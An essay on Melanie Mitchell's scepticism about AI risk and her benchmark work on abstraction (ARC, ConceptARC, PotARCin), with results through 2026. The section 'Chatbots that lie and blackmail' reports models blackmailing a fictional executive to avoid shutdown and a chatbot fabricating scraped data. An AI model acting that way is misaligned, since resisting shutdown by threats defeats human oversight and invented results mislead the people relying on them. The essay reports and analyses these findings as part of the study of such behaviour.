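Mitchell asked for scientific evidence and empirical data, not speculation. No superintelligent machine has ever existed, so nobody can supply a tested statistical model of how often such machines destroy civilizations. The lack of data makes it just as hard to show that the risk is tiny. One commenter under von Wendt's post suggested asking opponents who called such risks science fiction whether they meant "like, nuclear weapons in the 1930s". Physicists in that decade had no data on nuclear explosions, but they had good reasons to take the possibility seriously. How much evidence people need depends on what they want to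 do with it. Mitchell's standard is reasonable for a ban on AI research, but too strict for deciding whether to study the danger at all.

### The commentary episode

On 2 July 2023 MLST released a discussion between Scarfe and David Foster, who wrote a book on generative AI, about the debate. According to the show notes, they faulted Tegmark for giving no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction, and LeCun for being too general about why superintelligence was not near. They considered Bengio's claim about self-preservation unsubstantiated speculation. They "strongly agreed" with Mitchell, and called claims of an impending existential threat overblown and harmful to progress. Highlights from the debate opened Scarfe's second interview with Mitchell that September.

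Scarfe and Foster judged the speakers unevenly. They wanted LeCun to say in detail what current systems lacked and why nobody should fear superintelligence in the near future. Mitchell's claim needed the same support, because she had ruled out superintelligence for a longer period than LeCun had. They also concluded that no speaker had shown today's AI to be an existential threat, but that was not the motion. Bengio had said before the debate that today's AI was not what worried him.

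Their case against imminent AGI has three steps. Today's language models are narrow and lack a body, emotions and common sense. Human-level AI needs these things. Therefore human-level AI is not close. The second step is open to dispute, since Mitchell herself had conceded to Jim Rutt that a machine may not need anything like emotion. Even if that step is true, the conclusion follows only if the missing parts will take a long time to build. The show notes give no reason to think they will, since a list of what a system can't do today doesn't show how fast it is improving.

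Mitchell's own record shows the danger of skipping this step. In 2021, she told Rutt that ordinary conversation was far beyond any AI. She was judging by what AI could do at the time, which misled her about how it would progress over the next two years.

The sceptics were right about the shortest forecasts, however. Tegmark told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, perhaps even one, but it did not arrive in 2024 or 2025. In July 2023, Scarfe and Foster could fairly say that nobody had proved AGI was near. That is a much weaker claim than saying AGI was not imminent, and they had no comparable evidence that it was far away.

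Scarfe's own commentary sided with Mitchell, but his programme also featured the other side. In April 2024 MLST released extra material with Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture and a prominent voice among those who fear extinction from AI. It included footage from the day Leahy debated "Beff Jezos", the online name of a campaigner for faster AI development.

### Chatbots that lie and blackmail

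Two years after the debate, Mitchell had to explain systems that behaved much more like the ones Bengio had described. Urbain (2025) wrote in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* that Anthropic's Claude 4, threatened with being unplugged, had "lashed back" by blackmailing an engineer. Mitchell discussed this kind of story in July 2025 in *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, her last column for *Science*.

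The column describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers told models to play "Alex", an AI that read and sent email for a fictional company. Alex's ultimate goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the chief executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex with a system better suited to the company's new global outlook, shutting Alex down. In almost every test, the reasoning models tried to stop the shutdown by threatening the executive. One wrote out the conflict between its goal and the company's, noted the affair, and sent a veiled threat.

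Mitchell thinks two parts of models' training explain such behavior without any humanlike desires. First, models learn from human writing to play whatever character a prompt sets up, and science fiction is full of machines that attack people to save themselves. Second, developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to prefer helpful, agreeable replies, so models learn to flatter, and to invent results when they can't do what was asked. One of Mitchell's colleagues asked Claude to collect data from a website and got back perfectly formatted data that it had made up. Anthropic acknowledged that its test packed the important clues close together, which may have pushed the models towards using them.

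Anthropic has since accepted much of the role-playing explanation. In May 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company attributed the blackmail mainly to training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. This supports Mitchell's account of the cause well. It is less reassuring about the consequences, because a model that imitates a self-preserving machine and has access to a company's email can send the same threat as a machine that really wants to survive.

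Mitchell wrote that the models had resorted to blackmail only in tests, but that companies were now building agents that carry out tasks in the world on their own, which might expose more misbehavior. She considered the risks already serious and agreed with researchers who say that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. In 2023 she had told The Hub she was "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate AI, but she now thought that keeping AI under human control would conflict with most companies' commercial interests and with the political climate in the United States.

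Mitchell did not accept that AI has secret plans. In September 2025 she answered the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of an approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports her reply that training data explains his examples, which included an AI "teaching itself" new languages and chatbots pursuing hidden agendas. Her *Science* column also rejects the idea that AI has humanlike motives, but adds that a system can be dangerous without them. In June 2026 The Yale Review published her essay *Jagged Intelligence*, whose subtitle refers to "dangerous unknowns" at the heart of language models.

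## The September 2023 interview and the tests of abstraction that followed

MLST released Scarfe's second interview with Mitchell, *Prof. Melanie Mitchell 2.0*, on 10 September 2023, less than three months after the Munk debate. The interview is subtitled "AI Benchmarks are Broken!" and lasts about an hour. Much of it is about how anyone could tell whether a machine understands something.

According to MLST's summary, Mitchell argued that "understanding" is ill-defined and has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to say that an AI system simply does or doesn't understand. She also criticized an assumption behind popular benchmarks, that a machine which performs a task must have the general intelligence a person would need for it. A child who can multiply six-digit numbers in her head probably knows a lot about arithmetic, but a pocket calculator gets the same answers even though it can't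 determine when a problem calls for multiplication.

Mitchell wanted AI researchers to learn experimental method from developmental psychology. Babies can't explain what they are thinking, so psychologists vary a task to rule out simpler explanations of what a baby does. She also wanted AI researchers to publish the individual questions a system gets wrong. A score of 80% doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or all involve counting.

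About 39 minutes in, Scarfe said that GPT-4 had scored around 60% on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in a recent paper from Stanford and DeepMind. ARC is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. According to a correction in the show notes, the model was the older davinci3, its score was about 10%, and members of the programme's forum could not reproduce even that. The best result by any program at the time was about 31%, so a score of 60% would have nearly doubled it. Scarfe's scepticism doesn't explain the error, because it overstated GPT-4's performance.

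### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle in which each starting grid has three rows of three cells, with one gray cell in each row. In the finished grid, each row has a single color that depends on where its gray cell was. For example, a gray cell on the left might give a red row, one in the middle a yellow row, and one on the right a green row. If the gray cells in a new grid are in the middle, left and left positions, from top to bottom, the answer is a yellow row above two red ones. The solver must fill in all nine cells, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

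Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a person or machine learns a new skill from a few examples, so he wrote 1,000 puzzles that need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry. He kept 200 of them secret so that nobody could train a program on the answers.

### ConceptARC and the results of 2023

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) saw two problems with ARC. Many of its puzzles are hard even for people, and a program that solves one counting puzzle may not understand counting in general. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and wrote ten easy puzzles for each. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 test items.

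The puzzles on sameness show how this works. In one, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that point the same way. In a third, the grid is divided in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they aren't. A solver that has the concept of sameness should be able to solve all three.

People got 91% of the items right, the program that had won a 2020 ARC competition got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%, all with three guesses per item. The human figure is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded 67 of their 482 volunteers for giving useless explanations or failing the easiest puzzles. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 33% by giving it fuller instructions and a solved example. They also gave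 pictures of the 48 simplest puzzles to GPT-4V, the version that could process images. It solved at most a quarter of them, while people solved 95%.

The winning program in the competition searched through combinations of 142 grid operations that its author had written by hand. He said he didn't feel it brought AGI any closer. The program did best on a test of abstraction even though nobody credited it with abstraction, which illustrates Mitchell's complaint about benchmarks.

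### Right answers from unintended rules

By 2025 reasoning models had caught up with people on these puzzles. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, asked what the scores meant in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026). The paper takes its terms from cognitive science, where performance is the score on a test and competence is the general ability the test is supposed to measure.

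They tested three models on all 480 items, with one attempt each. In the text version, each grid is a table of numbers from 0 to 9 standing for colors. In the image version, the model gets a picture, as the people did. Some runs let the model write and execute Python code. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

| | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
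|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

The human score is lower than the 91% from 2023 because it counts only the first guess. Claude's text score of 60.2% would have risen to 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

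The models also had to state the rule they had used, as people had done in 2023 after each correct answer. One member of the team graded each rule and another checked the grade. A rule counted as intended if it used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, unintended if it fit all the examples but relied on something else, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. A volunteer wrote just that, and Claude's rule was nearly the same, so both counted as intended. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by color number, and removing the first two. This happened to fit the examples, but the color numbers are arbitrary, so coding red as 7 instead of 2 could have changed Gemini's answer without changing the picture. The graders marked the rule unintended, and it produced the wrong grid. o3's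 rule, which was to delete all the smallest objects, was incorrect because it did not fit every example.

Unintended rules can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solution is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest of them. The result was correct, so a test that scored only the grid would have given full credit.

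The next table shows the percentage of correct answers that came with each kind of rule. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

Excluding the rules that nobody could classify raises people's share of intended rules to 91%. About 9% of people's correct answers therefore rested on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% of o3's.

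The unintended rules often didn't work. The shares for o3's right and wrong answers together imply that its intended rules led to the correct grid about 96% of the time, and its unintended ones only about 55%. This is the best evidence in the study that the distinction between intended and unintended rules matters in practice, because a rule that fits the examples by coincidence tends to fail on the next case.

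On images, by contrast, the accuracy scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 with Python stated the rule for 40.0% of the items but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and for Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of the grid or misplaced an object. Wang, Huang and colleagues likewise argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that failures on ARC images come mainly from poor perception.

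The comparison with people is limited because they saw pictures, so they could not have used the color numbers, and nobody has tested them on the tables of numbers. The team also collected no rules from people who answered wrongly. Grading the rules took judgment, although four independent graders agreed about 85% of the time. When a model attempted the same item three times, its rule got the same grade each time in only about 55% of cases, so the examples above don't show fixed habits. The study covers only one benchmark and three models from 2025.

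A small follow-up tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original 2019 ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and on their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten numbers that stand for colors with symbols such as "&" and "@", much as Lewis and Mitchell had shuffled the alphabet. Across two runs, accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of the original accuracy must therefore have depended on the familiar numbers.

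### Consistency, and a look inside the models

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026). They checked 1,600 of them by hand and gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of three.

The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. The 23% seems to count against the models, because a solver that has fully grasped a rule should be able to apply it ten times, but the criterion is very strict. A person with a 10% chance of making a careless mistake on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, and the researchers didn't test any people.

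They also examined the numbers inside the model after it had read a puzzle's examples. These internal representations tended to be closer together for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recoloring objects. The researchers measured this by comparing a puzzle with two others, one that shared its operation and one that didn't. In the middle layers, the puzzle with the same operation was closer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still almost 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so visual resemblance explains little of the effect.

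This is evidence that the model groups different puzzles under something general, which is a kind of abstraction. But the grouping matched operations more closely than it matched Mitchell's concepts, such as "inside and outside", for which the figure was 64.5%. The evidence is also only correlational, since nobody has shown that the model uses these groupings to find its answers. And the study covered only open-weight models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

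*PotARCin*, which Mitchell and her colleagues posted in September 2026, tests whether a model can use one rule in five ways. The model has to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The name alludes to Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were only façades. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of ordinary ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests between 1% and 8% of the time.

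These drops look worse than they are, partly because a solver with an 85% chance on each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. The *PotARCin* team checked for this effect by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had already passed. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given five different tests and 20.2% of the time when given one kind of test five times, so the variety added about five percentage points. The team ran most models at low reasoning effort. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, but they did not measure how often people pass all five tests, so the models' scores of 1% to 8% can't be compared with human performance.

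### The ARC record

Machines have improved very quickly on ARC itself. The best entry in the 2024 contest solved about 54% of the private puzzles, and soon afterwards an early version of o3, at its high-effort setting, reached 88% on a similar set. Chollet and others then released ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each of its puzzles had been solved by at least two untrained members of the public, yet o3 scored only 3% in May 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

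Eighteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Contest entries, which must run offline, also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with short games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July. OpenAI blamed the test setup, and showed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model did much better if it could keep its earlier reasoning.

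ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, now reports scores on two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup. Its standard score was 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

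The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, because it treats them all alike. But people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, so the adapted setup is arguably closer to the conditions people play under. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That matters more than the score, since Chollet designed ARC to measure how much experience a solver needs to learn something new.

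### Has Mitchell moved the standard?

An obvious objection to Mitchell's recent work is that she changes her standard whenever models succeed. In 2023 she and her colleagues treated low scores as evidence that machines lacked abstraction. When the scores rose, they began to argue that high scores weren't enough to demonstrate abstraction.

The 2023 paper gives the objection some support. Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that good results across the varied puzzles for a concept would be "strong evidence" of a general understanding of it. They varied the puzzles so that a program was unlikely to solve most of a group by shortcuts. In the later study, o3, working from text with Python, got 90% of the "above and below" items and 93% of the "center" items right, while people got 69% and 84%. By the 2023 standard, those scores are strong evidence that o3 had a general understanding of both concepts.

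Mitchell's team also treated failure inconsistently. When they tested GPT-4V on pictures, they counted an answer as wrong if the model found the right rule but misdescribed the grid. They concluded that GPT-4V lacked robust abstraction. Two years later, Beger and colleagues showed that models can find the intended rule for a picture and still draw the wrong grid. The earlier conclusion may have been correct, but the scores alone didn't establish it.

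The distinction between performance and competence is still a good reply. Mitchell had written about shortcuts in 2021, and when GPT-4 was still failing most of ConceptARC, she told Scarfe that human tests may not measure the same thing in machines, so she didn't invent the distinction to explain away o3. It also helped the models on images, where the team concluded that the scores understated their ability. And a model could meet the standard it sets by stating the intended rules as often as people do and keeping its score when symbols replace the numbers. *PotARCin* is harder to defend this way because nobody knows what score a person would get.

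Chollet's ARC Prize has also openly changed its tests, and holds that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. After GPT-6 Astra's result, it repeated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed mechanics and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Gary Marcus, another of MLST's sceptical guests, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

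A new test is reasonable when the old one no longer distinguishes between systems, but it becomes a problem if the sceptic draws the same conclusion whatever the result. Mitchell's claim that models don't abstract as people do still holds, but more narrowly, since o3 stated the intended rule for most of the items it solved. The claim also matters less to the question of AGI than it did in 2023, because a machine could do most of what people do by methods that no person would use. Her team has graded the rules only of models from 2025, the best of which scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Her method could be used to test whether a model that scores 95.8% still relies on color numbers.
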